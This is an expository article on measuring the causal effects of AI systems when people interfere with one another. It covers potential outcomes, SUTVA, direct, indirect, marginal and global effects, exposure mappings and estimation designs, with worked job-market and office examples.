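# Measuring an AI system's causal footprint when people adapt to it

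## Causal effects, interference and the people who respond

The causal footprint of an AI system is the difference made by putting the system into use, or by its actions, compared with a stated alternative. Statisticians have measured such differences for about a century, first in farm and medical trials and later in schools, labour markets and online platforms. Their basic method works when each person's result depends only on what that person received. AI systems often break that condition because people learn from a system, copy or compete with others who use it, refuse to work without it, or change their plans in response to an AI agent (a system that takes actions of its own in pursuit of a goal).

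### Potential outcomes and random assignment

A *unit* is anything that can receive or go without a treatment, usually a person but sometimes a court case or a school class. A *potential outcome* is the outcome a unit would have under a given assignment of treatments, whether or not that assignment happens. In the simplest setting, unit i has two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) with the treatment and Yᵢ(0) without it, and the effect on that unit is the difference between them. If a clerk drafts a letter in 40 minutes with an AI assistant and would have needed 55 without one, the effect is a saving of 15 minutes. The clerk can write that letter for the first time only once, either with the assistant or without it, so one of the two times is always missing. For this reason, *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025) frames causal inference as a missing-data problem.

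The average is easier to reach. Over n units, the *average treatment effect* is

ATE = (1/n) Σᵢ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

As Hu, Li and Wager (2021) recall in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, random assignment gives a simple unbiased estimate of the effect: the mean outcome of the treated units minus the mean outcome of the untreated ones. Because chance alone decides who gets the treatment, skill and motivation are balanced on average between the two groups. "Unbiased" means that the errors would cancel over many repetitions of the random draw, though the estimate from any single trial can still be wrong.

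An online labour platform ran a large trial of this kind in the summer of 2021, described in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023). The platform randomly gave half of 480,948 new jobseekers a service that flagged spelling, grammar and style problems in their profiles, and gave the other half the ordinary form. Those given the service were 8% more likely to find work, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 13%.

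Such a trial has an estimand, a design and an estimator, which are easy to confuse. The *estimand* is the exact quantity the study aims to learn, which researchers define before choosing how to estimate it. In this trial, it is the average change in a jobseeker's chance of being hired that results from an offer of writing help. The *design* is the procedure that determines who gets which treatment and what the researchers record, here a random draw at registration. The *estimator* is the calculation that turns the records into an estimate, here a comparison of hiring rates. A bigger sample improves the estimate but doesn't change the estimand, so a study can produce a very precise estimate of a quantity nobody needed to know.

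One dataset can also be used to estimate several effects. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a tool that writes cover letters, which the platform Freelancer.com gave to members on its higher-priced plans in April 2023. Access was not random, so they compared how outcomes changed over time for workers with and without it. Access raised the chance of a callback (a private chat with the employer) by 0.38 percentage points, about 5% of the usual rate. Using the tool raised it by 3.22 points, over eight times as much, because workers with access used the tool for only some of their letters. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the effect of being assigned an AI tool and the effect of using it as distinct estimands and recommends reporting them separately. Cui, Dias and Ye call their callback evidence suggestive,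 since modest departures from their assumption that both groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends could erase the effect of access.

### The assumption that AI systems break

Writing only two potential outcomes per unit relies on the *stable unit treatment value assumption*, or SUTVA, which has two parts: a unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment, and the treatment has no hidden versions. Some authors, including Bhadra and Schweinberger, use the name for the first part alone. When one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome, statisticians call this *interference*. The term doesn't imply meddling, and even a helpful colleague can cause interference.

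*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives an office example of interference. An employee with an AI assistant passes AI-generated templates to colleagues in the comparison group. The colleagues do better work, which narrows the gap between the groups and makes the assistant look less useful than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how AI model reports should present chemical and biological evaluations, lists a related problem in studies that compare people with and without AI tools, which is that participants in the comparison group may use commercial AI tools after hours. This is non-compliance, because the participants have changed their own treatment, and it calls for a different remedy. It would be interference if they instead picked up tips from a participant who has the AI.

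Hidden versions of a treatment are almost routine in studies of AI. If a study uses a model over the internet, the developer may update it partway through without notice. People treated before and after the update then use different systems, and the average effect blends the two, one of which may no longer exist when the results appear. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners who run trials of people working with AI, and rapidly changing models were among the difficulties they reported.

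Researchers sometimes defend SUTVA by pointing out that their sample is thinly spread, as *The impact of extracurricular education on socioeconomic mobility in Japan* (2025) does for a survey of 7,817 people. Thin sampling makes it unlikely that respondents affect each other, but people outside the sample can still affect them. If extra lessons help some children win places at the expense of others, a child in the survey can lose a place to one who wasn't surveyed. Similarly, participants in a small trial of an AI tool can be affected by the millions of people who already use it.

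Without SUTVA, each unit has 2ⁿ potential outcomes, one for every way of assigning the treatment across all n units. For 100 people, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ per person. Hu and colleagues conclude that there is no longer a single obvious average effect to estimate, and researchers have to choose among direct, indirect, global and other effects.

### One hundred applicants and fifty jobs

The answers can differ widely. Suppose 100 equally able applicants compete for 50 jobs. An AI writing tool makes a user 1.5 times as likely to be hired as a non-user, and employers fill all 50 jobs regardless.

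Suppose half of 100 applicants for 50 jobs use the tool, and users are 1.5 times as likely as non-users to get a job. If p is a non-user's chance, then 50 × 1.5p + 50 × p = 50, which gives p = 0.4. So 60% of users (30 people) and 40% of non-users (20 people) get a job, a gap of 20 percentage points. If everyone uses the tool, it gives no one an advantage, and 50% get a job, the same as before the tool existed.

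A randomised trial that gave the tool to half the applicants would correctly find the 20-point gap, but that figure would be a poor forecast of what happens when all applicants have the tool. The outcome with the tool has no single value because it depends on how many other applicants use it. A lone user among 99 non-users has a chance of about 75%, which falls to 60% when half the applicants use the tool and to 50% when all do.

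Evidence from real markets supports some of the example's assumptions better than others. Van Inwegen and colleagues say they cannot measure crowd-out, meaning jobs that the helped applicants took from others. They expect it to be small, because new entrants on the platform compete with established workers. Cui and colleagues found no discernible change in the share of jobs filled after the cover-letter tool arrived, which fits the assumption of a fixed stock of jobs. The assumption that the advantage stays at 1.5 looks weaker, because employers learned to discount closely tailored letters. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it.

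Assuming equal ability also hides changes in who gets hired. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, built a model of the same platform from data that predate large language models, then simulated a market in which written applications no longer reveal anything about ability. Hiring per posted job fell by only 1.5%, but workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. A count of filled jobs would miss this change, because total hiring can return to nearly its old level even when different people are hired.

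### How people's responses carry effects

Competition is one of six ways that people's responses carry the effects of an AI system. The others are learning within one person, influence between people, retraining on people's data, refusal to take part, and deliberate reaction to an agent.

Interference can arise when one decision-maker learns from case to case. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a single judge saw a computed risk score for even-numbered cases and none for odd-numbered ones. The analysis assumed the cases were independent. But a judge who often sees scores may come to rely on them, and one who sees them prove wrong may stop, so one defendant's treatment can affect the decision about the next, even if the two never meet. In the simplest of their models, the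 judge follows the score only once the share of past cases that came with one has passed a threshold. If that threshold is 60%, a trial that shows scores in half the cases would find no effect, while under a full roll-out the judge would follow the score almost every time. The trial would therefore understate the effect of full adoption, whereas the job-market trial overstates it. Raji and Liu drew their models from psychology and explored them by simulation, so their work shows how such trials can go wrong but not how often they do.

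Influence between people comes in two forms, which Bhadra and Schweinberger illustrate with advertisements for designer clothes. A teenager who sees an advertisement may forward it to a friend, which spreads the treatment itself. Alternatively, the teenager may buy the clothes, and the friend may admire them and buy some too, without ever learning of the advertisement. This second form, in which people respond to others' behaviour or outcomes rather than their treatments, is a *peer effect*. It is hard to identify because, with data from a single moment, researchers cannot separate it from a taste the two friends already shared.

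People competing for something scarce can affect each other without any contact or copying. The applicants who lost out at 40% may never have heard of the tool.

Retraining lets people affect one another through the system itself, because what they write and click becomes training data for the next version of the model, which reaches everybody. The same problem arises in studies of training, where the units are pieces of data. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, name interference between treated units as the characteristic weakness of studies that try to draw many comparisons from a single training run. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), on methods for telling whether a given record was in a model's training data, describes this interference as complete, because one model learns from all the records jointly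 and any record can affect the result for any other. Its formal results for this setting assume a stable training algorithm, roughly one whose output barely shifts when a single record changes.

Refusal to take part also distorts the comparison. Measuring what an AI tool does requires some people to work without it. People who have come to depend on the tool may decline tasks they would have to do without it, or decline to join a trial that might take it away, and they are probably the people for whom it matters most. Their refusal removes them from the data, and sometimes the work they decline is never done. This need not be interference, since one person's treatment doesn't have to change another person's outcome.

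People sometimes notice what an AI agent is doing and deliberately react to it. For example, a warehouse manager sees a robot moving stock to the wrong bay and switches it off, or a trader notices a purchasing agent buying heavily and raises the price. The agent's action led to each reaction, but a person chose how to react, so it is not obvious whether the reaction is the agent's effect or the person's.

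### Footprints, penalties and audits

"Causal footprint" is a working label for these effects, and it can't be measured until someone specifies the alternative world. Different alternatives can give different correct answers. Suppose an applicant uses the writing tool while half the pool does. Compared with a world without the tool, her chances are 10 points higher (60% instead of 50%). Compared with a world in which she alone gives it up, they are about 20 points higher. Compared with a world in which an identical product takes the tool's place, they are the same.

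An *impact penalty* builds a number of this kind into an artificial agent's objective. Designers cannot list everything an agent should leave alone, so they subtract from its reward a term that grows as the agent moves the world further from a *baseline*, the state of the world used for comparison. In outline, the agent maximises task reward − λ × distance from the baseline, where λ sets the weight on change. The agent needs to estimate this distance for every action it considers before it acts. Nobody can run a randomised trial for each one, so the agent has to rely on predictions, including predictions of how people will respond.

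A *deployment audit* is an internal or outside reviewer's assessment of how a deployed system affects the people it reaches. Raji and Liu similarly argue for judging a predictive system by how its introduction changes decisions and their consequences, whereas much of machine learning evaluates only the accuracy of the predictions. An auditor works mostly from records and experiments, after people have begun to adapt, and has to report the result to others. The template for reporting findings in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would suit such a report. It has fields for the population, the form of AI access, the size of the change, the period and the counterfactual, where the auditor has to state what would have happened otherwise.

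## Which effect is meant: direct, indirect, marginal and global

Ana, Ben and Chloe apply for one job. Each may use an AI writing tool, and a user is again 1.5 times as likely as a non-user to get the job. Their choices can combine in eight ways, so Ana has eight potential outcomes, which here are her chances of getting the job. If neither rival uses the tool, using it raises her chance from 33% to 43%. If one rival uses it, her chance rises from 29% to 38%, and if both do, from 25% to 33%. The tool's effect on Ana's chance is therefore 10, 9 or 8 percentage points, depending on how many rivals use it.

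Each of n applicants has 2ⁿ potential outcomes, one for each possible assignment of treatments to the group. This gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ effects of an applicant's own treatment, one for each combination of the others' treatments. *A systematic investigation of classical causal inference strategies under mis-specification* (Karwa and Airoldi, 2018) arranges the outcomes in a table with a row for each unit and a column for each assignment. An experiment reveals one column, but a causal effect compares two columns or averages over several. Even three applicants give 28 pairs of columns to choose from. Under SUTVA the choice hardly matters, because each row contains only two distinct values and the usual comparisons all give the same average treatment effect, but with interference they give different numbers.

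### Effects on oneself and on everyone else

Hu and colleagues deal with the changing background by averaging over it. Let W be the list of treatments that a random assignment produces, and W₋ᵢ the same list without person i. Then

Direct effect = (1/n) Σᵢ E[Yᵢ(wᵢ = 1; W₋ᵢ) − Yᵢ(wᵢ = 0; W₋ᵢ)]

The formula compares each person's outcome with and without their own treatment, keeping everyone else's treatment as assigned. E is the average over possible assignments, with the potential outcomes held fixed. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each toss a fair coin to decide whether to use the tool, Ana faces no rival with the tool a quarter of the time, one rival half the time, and two a quarter of the time. Her gains in these cases are 10, 9 and 8 points, so her average gain is 9 points. By symmetry, Ben and Chloe have the same average gain.

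Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, call the same quantity the "expected average treatment effect". They show that ordinary estimators get close to it in large samples even if the researcher wrongly assumes there is no interference, as long as each unit affects few enough others. The usual confidence intervals may still be wrong.

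The indirect effect switches the same treatment on and off but adds up what happens to other people:

Indirect effect = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ E[Yⱼ(wᵢ = 1; W₋ᵢ) − Yⱼ(wᵢ = 0; W₋ᵢ)]

There is only one job, so whatever Ana gains, Ben and Chloe lose between them, and the indirect effect is −9 points. The formula divides by the number of people, not the number of pairs, so it gives the effect of one person's treatment on all the others combined. *Design-Based Weighted Regression Estimators for Average and Conditional Spillover Effects* (Fang and Forastiere, 2025) treats this as one of many ways to weight the effects of one unit on another. Some of the alternatives average the effects over a person's contacts instead of adding them up, and would put the spillover here at −4.5 points per rival. A reader who sees a small "spillover effect" in a paper needs to know whether it is a total or an average per person,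 because a tiny loss to each of a thousand people can outweigh a large gain to one.

The *overall effect* is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. It is the total change in everyone's outcomes, including the person's own, when one person's treatment changes. For the three applicants, it is zero.

The *global treatment effect* involves no averaging over assignments. It compares the column in which everyone has the treatment with the column in which no one does:

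Global treatment effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [Yᵢ(1, …, 1) − Yᵢ(0, …, 0)]

This is also zero for the three applicants, because each has a one-in-three chance in both cases. The names vary between papers. Karwa and Airoldi, for instance, call the global effect the "total effect" and use "direct effect" to mean the effect on one person when nobody else has the treatment.

### Why the two effects sum to a policy effect

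The overall effect has a practical meaning, which Hu and colleagues establish in a short theorem. Suppose each person receives the treatment with probability π, independently of everyone else, as if each had their own weighted coin. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli design. The *marginal policy effect* is the rate at which the average outcome changes as π rises:

Marginal policy effect = d/dπ E[(1/n) Σᵢ Yᵢ]

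According to the theorem, at every value of π,

direct effect + indirect effect = marginal policy effect

The proof takes one person's coin at a time. Let person k receive the treatment with probability πₖ. The expected outcome of any person i, who may be k or someone else, is then

E[Yᵢ] = πₖ E[Yᵢ(wₖ = 1; W₋ₖ)] + (1 − πₖ) E[Yᵢ(wₖ = 0; W₋ₖ)]

Because the coins are independent, changing πₖ does nothing to the other people's treatments, and neither expectation on the right depends on πₖ. The expression is a straight line in πₖ, with slope

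E[Yᵢ(wₖ = 1; W₋ₖ) − Yᵢ(wₖ = 0; W₋ₖ)]

which is the average effect of k's treatment on i. Raising π raises all n probabilities together, so the total rate of change is the sum of these slopes over every k and every i, divided by n. The terms in which i and k are the same person make up the direct effect, and the remaining terms make up the indirect effect.

The argument allows people to affect one another in any way, including by competing, copying or teaching, and the potential outcomes can take any values. It does require each person's treatment to be assigned independently. If exactly 50 of 100 people must receive a tool, one person's chance can rise only if someone else's falls, so the slope for person k no longer isolates the effect of k's treatment.

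Hu and colleagues give the example of vouchers that help people buy a home. The direct effect is how much a voucher helps its holder to buy, and the indirect effect is how much that holder crowds out other buyers. A housing ministry thinking of issuing slightly more vouchers needs to know the sum of the two, because a voucher that only changes who buys a house doesn't raise the rate of home ownership.

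### The job market at every level of use

The 100 applicants for 50 jobs can now be followed from no use of the tool to universal use. If a share p of them use it, the earlier assumptions give

non-user's chance = 0.5 / (1 + 0.5p)

user's chance = 0.75 / (1 + 0.5p)

The direct effect is the difference, 0.25 / (1 + 0.5p). These formulas assume a pool large enough that one person's choice barely changes p. For 100 applicants, the exact direct effect differs from this value by less than half a percentage point.

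| Share using the tool | Non-user's chance | User's chance | Direct effect (points) | Indirect effect (points) | Non-user's loss compared with no tool (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 75.0% | +25.0 | −25.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 45.5% | 68.2% | +22.7 | −22.7 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 40.0% | 60.0% | +20.0 | −20.0 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 35.7% | 53.6% | +17.9 | −17.9 | 14.3 |
| 100% | 33.3% | 50.0% | +16.7 | −16.7 | 16.7 |

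In the first row the user is the first person to adopt the tool, and in the last row the non-user is the only one left without it.

The direct effect falls from 25 points to about 17 as the tool spreads, and the indirect effect cancels it at every level of adoption. When half the pool uses the tool, one more user gains 20 points, while each existing user loses about 0.24 of a point and each non-user about 0.16. These losses add up to 20 points across the pool, so the marginal policy effect is zero. The global effect is also zero, because half the applicants get a job whether everyone has the tool or nobody does.

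The direct and indirect effects cancel exactly only because the number of jobs is fixed. If better applications led employers to fill one extra vacancy for every ten extra users, the marginal policy effect would be +10 points, and the indirect effect would be 10 points smaller in size than the direct effect.

Although the average effect is zero, the tool shifts chances from applicants who don't use it to those who do. An applicant who never uses it has a 50% chance before it arrives and a 33% chance once almost everyone else has it. Every applicant still has a good reason to adopt the tool at every stage.

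### Hudgens and Halloran's effects

The last column of the table corresponds to a different definition of the indirect effect, from *Toward Causal Inference with Interference* (2008) by the biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran, which shaped much of the later work. They compare an untreated person's expected outcome under two levels of coverage. For a job market with no users and one in which half the applicants use the tool, the difference is 40% − 50% = −10 points. Hu and colleagues' indirect effect at half coverage is −20 points. Both figures are correct because they measure different effects. The first is the effect of all the users together on one non-user, and the second is the effect of one additional user on everyone else combined. Estimating Hudgens and Halloran's effect requires groups with different levels of coverage, such as several separate job markets, whereas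 a single experiment is enough to define and estimate Hu and colleagues' version.

Their direct effect looks more familiar:

(1/n) Σᵢ {E[Yᵢ | Wᵢ = 1] − E[Yᵢ | Wᵢ = 0]}

The marginal effect is the expected outcome of people who happen to receive the treatment, minus that of people who don't. *Causal Identification under Interference* (2026) identifies it as the target of the ordinary difference in means, which most trials report. When treatment is assigned independently, the marginal effect equals the direct effect defined earlier. Under other designs, it can differ from zero even when no one's own treatment affects their outcome.

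In a hypothetical office team of four, a manager draws two names at random to receive an AI assistant. The assistant saves its holder no time directly, but each holder sends templates to all three colleagues, and each set of templates saves its recipient 10 minutes a day. A holder gets templates from the one other holder and saves 10 minutes, while a colleague without an assistant gets them from both holders and saves 20. The direct effect, as Hudgens and Halloran defined it in 2008, is the difference of −10 minutes, even though switching one person's assistant on or off, with the others' left alone, would not change that person's own time. The draw causes the gap, because anyone who gets one of the two assistants has one fewer holder among their colleagues. If a separate coin toss had decided whether each person got an assistant, both groups would have had 1.5 other holders on average, and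 the gap would vanish. Sävje and colleagues, who include Hudgens, describe the 2008 quantity as the combined effect of changing a person's treatment and changing the experimental design.

In large, loosely connected populations the discrepancy is often too small to matter. Karwa and Airoldi calculate it for a simple model in which each treated contact adds a fixed amount γ to a person's outcome. When a set number of people are treated, the difference in means misses the effect of a person's own treatment by −γ times the share of possible pairs who are in contact. Everyone in the team of four is in contact, so the error is the full 10 minutes. In a firm of 1,000 where each person swaps templates with five others, about 0.5% of pairs are in contact, so the error is about three seconds. *Design-Based Inference for Spatial Experiments under Unknown Interference* (2020) similarly finds that the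 gap between the two kinds of assignment typically becomes negligible in large samples when interference is local.

In small groups, comparing treated people with untreated people can make a treatment look harmful when it isn't, and medicine has the clearest cases. *Interpretation of the individual effect under treatment spillover*, a short note on a related definition, describes a hypothetical trial among people who inject drugs. In each group, one member receives naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, and training in how to give it. People who have overdosed can rarely treat themselves, so the kit mainly protects the holder's companions. Comparing holders with companions therefore makes the kit look harmful to its holder, although it harms nobody. *Randomization for the susceptibility effect of an infectious disease intervention* (2018) shows that the same can happen with a treatment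 that protects its recipients and makes them less likely to infect others. Hudgens and Halloran's direct effect can make such a treatment look harmful under the randomisation scheme they proposed.

The contrast answers one question, stated in the naloxone note: given that someone in my group will be treated, am I better off if it is me? A company that buys exactly one AI licence per team might want to know whether a team member is better off holding the licence than having a teammate hold it. But the contrast is a poor measure of whether the assistant helps the person who uses it.

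### From a small change to a full roll-out

The global treatment effect is the integral of the marginal policy effect as coverage, π, goes from 0 (none) to 1 (full). If the marginal effect is the same at every level of coverage, a trial at one level is enough to find both effects. Otherwise, a marginal effect measured at 50% coverage can be a poor estimate of the global effect.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the dependence on coverage with three invented formulas for a person's outcome. In each, W is 1 if the person has the treatment and 0 if not, and e is the share of the person's contacts who have it.

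- *Linear:* ⅔W + ⅓e.
- *Saturating:* 1 − (1 − e)²(1 − W/2), which resembles herd immunity. A person gains most from treatment, their own or other people's, when few contacts have it.
- *Reversing:* W{e − 3(e − ½)³}. Only treated people benefit, and how much they benefit rises and falls with the share of treated contacts.

For people with many contacts, the formulas give these values:

| Formula | Marginal effect at 0% | Marginal effect at 50% | Marginal effect at 100% | Global effect |
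|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Saturating | 2.5 | 0.875 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 0.375 | 1 | −0.625 | 0.625 |

Under the saturating formula, a pilot among the first few users would give an estimate two and a half times the true global effect, while a study near full coverage would find almost no effect and might lead someone to cancel a programme that works. Under the reversing formula, the average outcome peaks when about 94% of people have the treatment, so treating the rest makes things worse on average, even though universal treatment is much better than none.

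Thresholds cause the opposite mistake to saturation. For the judge in Raji and Liu's model with a 60% threshold, the marginal effect at 50% is roughly zero, and nearly all of the global effect occurs in a narrow band around 60%.

Better statistics cannot fully remove this problem. Hu and colleagues consider a population in which about 30% of people have been vaccinated. Data from it can support an estimate of the indirect effect at 30%, but they doubt that anyone could use the same data to work out what would happen at 50% without a model of how the infection spreads or observations from elsewhere. *Rerandomization under Interference* (2026) points out that the value of the direct effect also depends on the assignment distribution over which it averages. According to Sävje and colleagues, under suitable conditions, the direct effect from one design is informative about designs close to it.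 Moving from a 50% trial to a 55% programme may therefore be safe, but launching to every applicant on a platform is a much bigger step. A deployment audit should choose between a marginal and a global estimand at the start.

### One user alone and one user among many

A person's gain from a treatment also depends on how many other people are treated. In the job market, that gain shrinks from 25 points for the first user to about 17 for the last. Karwa and Airoldi's direct effect is the first user's gain, averaged over everyone who could be that user. Both this effect and the global effect are fixed contrasts, because they specify everyone's treatment exactly. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin, 2026) shows that estimating such contrasts under standard designs can require samples that grow exponentially with the number of people who affect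 each person.

A person can gain more from treatment when their contacts are treated too. Under the reversing formula, a treated person gains 0.375 if none of their contacts are treated and 0.625 if all of them are. An AI tool for sharing notes might behave like this, since it is of little use until colleagues have it too.

Huber (2026), in *Doubly robust estimation of direct and spillover effects using multiple pre-treatment periods*, sets out how the two kinds of gain fit together. He starts from the total effect on the treated, which compares treated people's outcomes under the programme with what they would have been had nobody received the treatment. With half the applicants using the tool, users have a 60% chance instead of 50%, a total effect of +10 points. This splits in two ways:

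- The applicant's own use within the programme adds 20 points (from 40% to 60%), and other people's use takes away 10 (from 50% to 40%).
- The applicant's own use in isolation adds 25 points (from 50% to 75%), and other people's use takes away 15 (from 75% to 60%).

The two splits differ because the tool is worth less when others have it. In Huber's account, which one to use depends on the policy question. The gain within the programme describes the programme as it ran. The gain in isolation matters for someone planning to scale the programme down or start it somewhere new, where the first users will have few other users around them.

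The same arithmetic breaks down the 20-point gap that a randomised trial would find in this market. Huber notes that when the programme also affects the comparison group, the gap between the groups equals the total effect on the treated minus the spillover on the untreated. Here that is 10 − (−10) = 20, so half of the tool's apparent benefit is harm to the people without it. When almost everyone uses the tool, the gap is about 17 points, and all of it is harm to the people who don't.

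Spillovers can also make a programme look less effective than it is. Huber reanalyses a 1919 policy under which the United States licensed enemy-owned patents to American firms. Patenting rose in the licensed areas of technology and also in closely related areas without licences. A study that used those related areas as its comparison group would have subtracted the spillover from the programme's estimated effect.

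## Exposure mappings: summarising what reaches each person

A person and ten colleagues, each with or without an AI assistant, can have 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations of access. A trial shows the person's outcome under only one of them. To compare outcomes across people, a researcher has to treat many of these combinations as equivalent. An *exposure mapping* is a function that does this by reducing everyone's treatments to the few features assumed to matter for one person.

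Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, write the mapping as

Dᵢ = f(z, θᵢ)

Here z is the list of everyone's treatments, θᵢ describes person i (for instance, who their colleagues are), and Dᵢ is the person's exposure. The mapping is correct if any two assignments that give a person the same exposure also give that person the same outcome:

if f(z, θᵢ) = f(z′, θᵢ), then Yᵢ(z) = Yᵢ(z′)

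Three mappings for an AI assistant show how much the choice matters.

| Mapping | Possible exposures with ten colleagues | What the researcher assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Own access only | 2 | Colleagues' access has no effect |
| Own access and the share of colleagues with access | 22 | It doesn't matter which colleagues have access |
| Own access and whether any colleague has access | 4 | One colleague with access is as good as ten |

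The first mapping is the no-interference part of SUTVA. The other two also assume that nobody outside the ten colleagues affects the person. Karwa and colleagues recommend separating the assumption about who can affect a person from the assumption about how to add up those people's treatments.

Field researchers usually choose a mapping based on what they know of the setting. *Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference* (Tiwari and Basu, 2026) describes a study of weather insurance in rural China. That study used the share of a person's contacts who had received the treatment, because the researchers suspected that its effects spread by word of mouth. A mapping can also include a person's own history of using the assistant, but it doesn't show whether colleagues matter because they have the assistant or because their work has changed.

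### From exposures to estimates

Suppose a firm tosses a coin for each employee to decide who gets an assistant, and a researcher uses the third mapping. Aronow and Samii's method then has four steps.

1. For each employee, add up the probabilities of all the assignments that would produce a given exposure. An employee with two colleagues has a 1 in 8 chance that none of the three gets an assistant. With ten colleagues, the chance is 1 in 2,048. If there are too many assignments to list, a computer can repeat the random draw thousands of times and count.
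2. Run the trial once and record each employee's exposure and outcome.
3. Divide each outcome by the probability that this employee would have the exposure they had.
4. For each exposure, add up these weighted outcomes and divide by the total number of employees. The difference between two such averages is the estimated effect.

With πᵢ(d) as person i's probability of exposure d, the average in step 4 is

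(1/n) Σ Yᵢ / πᵢ(d), summed over the people whose exposure was d

The weights are needed because a fair coin doesn't give everyone the same chance of each exposure. Employees with few colleagues are far more likely to have no exposure, so they would dominate an unweighted no-exposure group. Someone with a 1 in 8 chance of having no exposure counts eight times when they land in that group, so they count once per draw on average.

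Aronow and Samii used a simulation based on friendship data from 144 American school classes to show what happens without the weights. They set the true effect of having a treated friend at about half an extra after-school activity per student. The unweighted comparison overstated this effect by 0.42 activities, and none of its 95% confidence intervals in 500 runs contained the true value. This happened because students with more friends were more likely to have a treated one and also did more activities. The weighted estimate showed no visible bias.

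They then applied the method to a real experiment on reducing conflict in 56 middle schools. Half the schools hosted a programme, and half of a pre-selected group of students in each host school took part. The outcome was whether students said they had worn a wristband endorsing the programme. In the other schools, essentially none said they had. Among students who didn't take part but had a friend who did, the share who reported wearing one rose by 15 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 21). Among participants with participating friends, it rose by 30 points (26 to 34). The estimate for participants with no participating friend was almost the same, at 31 points, but the interval ran from 3 to 58.

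### Exposures that almost never happen

The method requires every person to have some chance of each exposure being compared, a condition called *positivity*. Aronow and Samii therefore restricted the school analysis to the 2,050 students who could have had every exposure. But even a nonzero chance can be too small to use.

If a coin toss decides whether each person gets the assistant, the probability that an employee and all ten colleagues get it is (1/2)¹¹, or 1 in 2,048, and the probability that none of them gets it is the same. In a firm of 2,000 where everyone has ten colleagues, about one employee would be in each position. An estimate of the global treatment effect would use only those two people's outcomes, each multiplied by 2,048. The "any colleague" mapping doesn't solve the problem, because its no-exposure group still consists of people with ten untreated colleagues.

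Each additional colleague halves the expected number of usable people, so the sample has to double to compensate. The required sample size therefore grows exponentially, and Karwa and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator can avoid this if the design ignores the network. Well-connected people make the problem worse. In the network of 3,000 people that Karwa and colleagues simulated, the best-connected person had 222 contacts, and 162 people would practically never be treated while all their contacts went untreated, even in 10,000 repeats of the random draw.

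This loss of precision affects fixed contrasts, such as the global treatment effect and a lone first user's gain, but not the direct effect, which averages over an allocation policy. If the policy and the trial both use a fair coin, every employee's outcome is informative and has a weight of only 2. Some precision is still lost because employees who share colleagues don't provide independent evidence. In a network with few shared contacts, the required sample grows roughly with the square of the number of contacts.

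The easier estimate can't substitute for the harder one. Repeating the half-coverage trial in the job market would never show the 25-point gain that a lone first user gets.

Fixed contrasts become practical to estimate when the design deliberately produces the necessary exposures. The simplest way is to assign whole clusters of people together. Karwa et al. also propose a design that needs no natural clusters. Everyone draws a random number, and a person becomes focal if their number is lower than those of all their colleagues and their colleagues' colleagues. One coin toss then decides whether the focal person and all their colleagues get the assistant. The table compares designs for a person with ten colleagues.

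| Design | All eleven have the assistant | None of the eleven has it |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each person | 1 in 2,048 | 1 in 2,048 |
| 10% chance for each person | 1 in 100 billion | about 1 in 3 |
| Coin toss for each cluster, the eleven spread over four clusters | 1 in 16 | 1 in 16 |
| Coin toss for each cluster, the eleven all in one cluster | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Focal people chosen by random number | 1 in 202 | 1 in 202 |

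The last row gives the chance of becoming a focal person with that result, assuming that the ten colleagues have no other colleagues in common. A lone user's gain is easier to estimate, because a focal person only needs a lower number than each of their own colleagues. Those colleagues all go without the assistant, and a coin flip decides whether the focal person gets it. Each of the two exposures then has a chance of 1 in 22. All designs based on clusters or focal people require the researcher to know before the trial starts who can affect whom.

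### When the mapping is wrong

Few researchers know enough about an office or a market to believe that their mapping is exactly right. Sävje (2021), in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, points out that a mapping has two separate roles. It defines the effect the researcher wants to learn about, and it encodes the assumption that nothing else about the assignment matters. A researcher can reasonably ask how much it helps to have a colleague with an AI assistant while accepting that help may also arrive in other ways.

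Sävje keeps the first role and drops the second. For each person, he averages the outcome over all the assignments that lead to a given exposure:

ȳᵢ(d) = E[Yᵢ(Z) | Dᵢ = d]

The *expected exposure effect* of exposure a compared with exposure b is then

(1/n) Σᵢ [ȳᵢ(a) − ȳᵢ(b)]

This quantity is the ordinary exposure effect if the mapping is correct. However wrong the mapping is, the quantity still has a definite value, and Aronow and Samii's weighted estimator is unbiased for it.

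But the value, like that of the direct effect, depends on the design. Suppose each colleague with an assistant saves a person three minutes a day, but the researcher records only whether any colleague has one. For someone with ten colleagues, the "effect of having a colleague with access" is 15 minutes in a coin-toss trial, because people with at least one such colleague have five on average. In a trial that gives access to 10% of employees, it is 4.6 minutes. Both estimates would be correct for their own design, but a reader who compared them might wrongly conclude that the assistant worked better in one firm than in the other.

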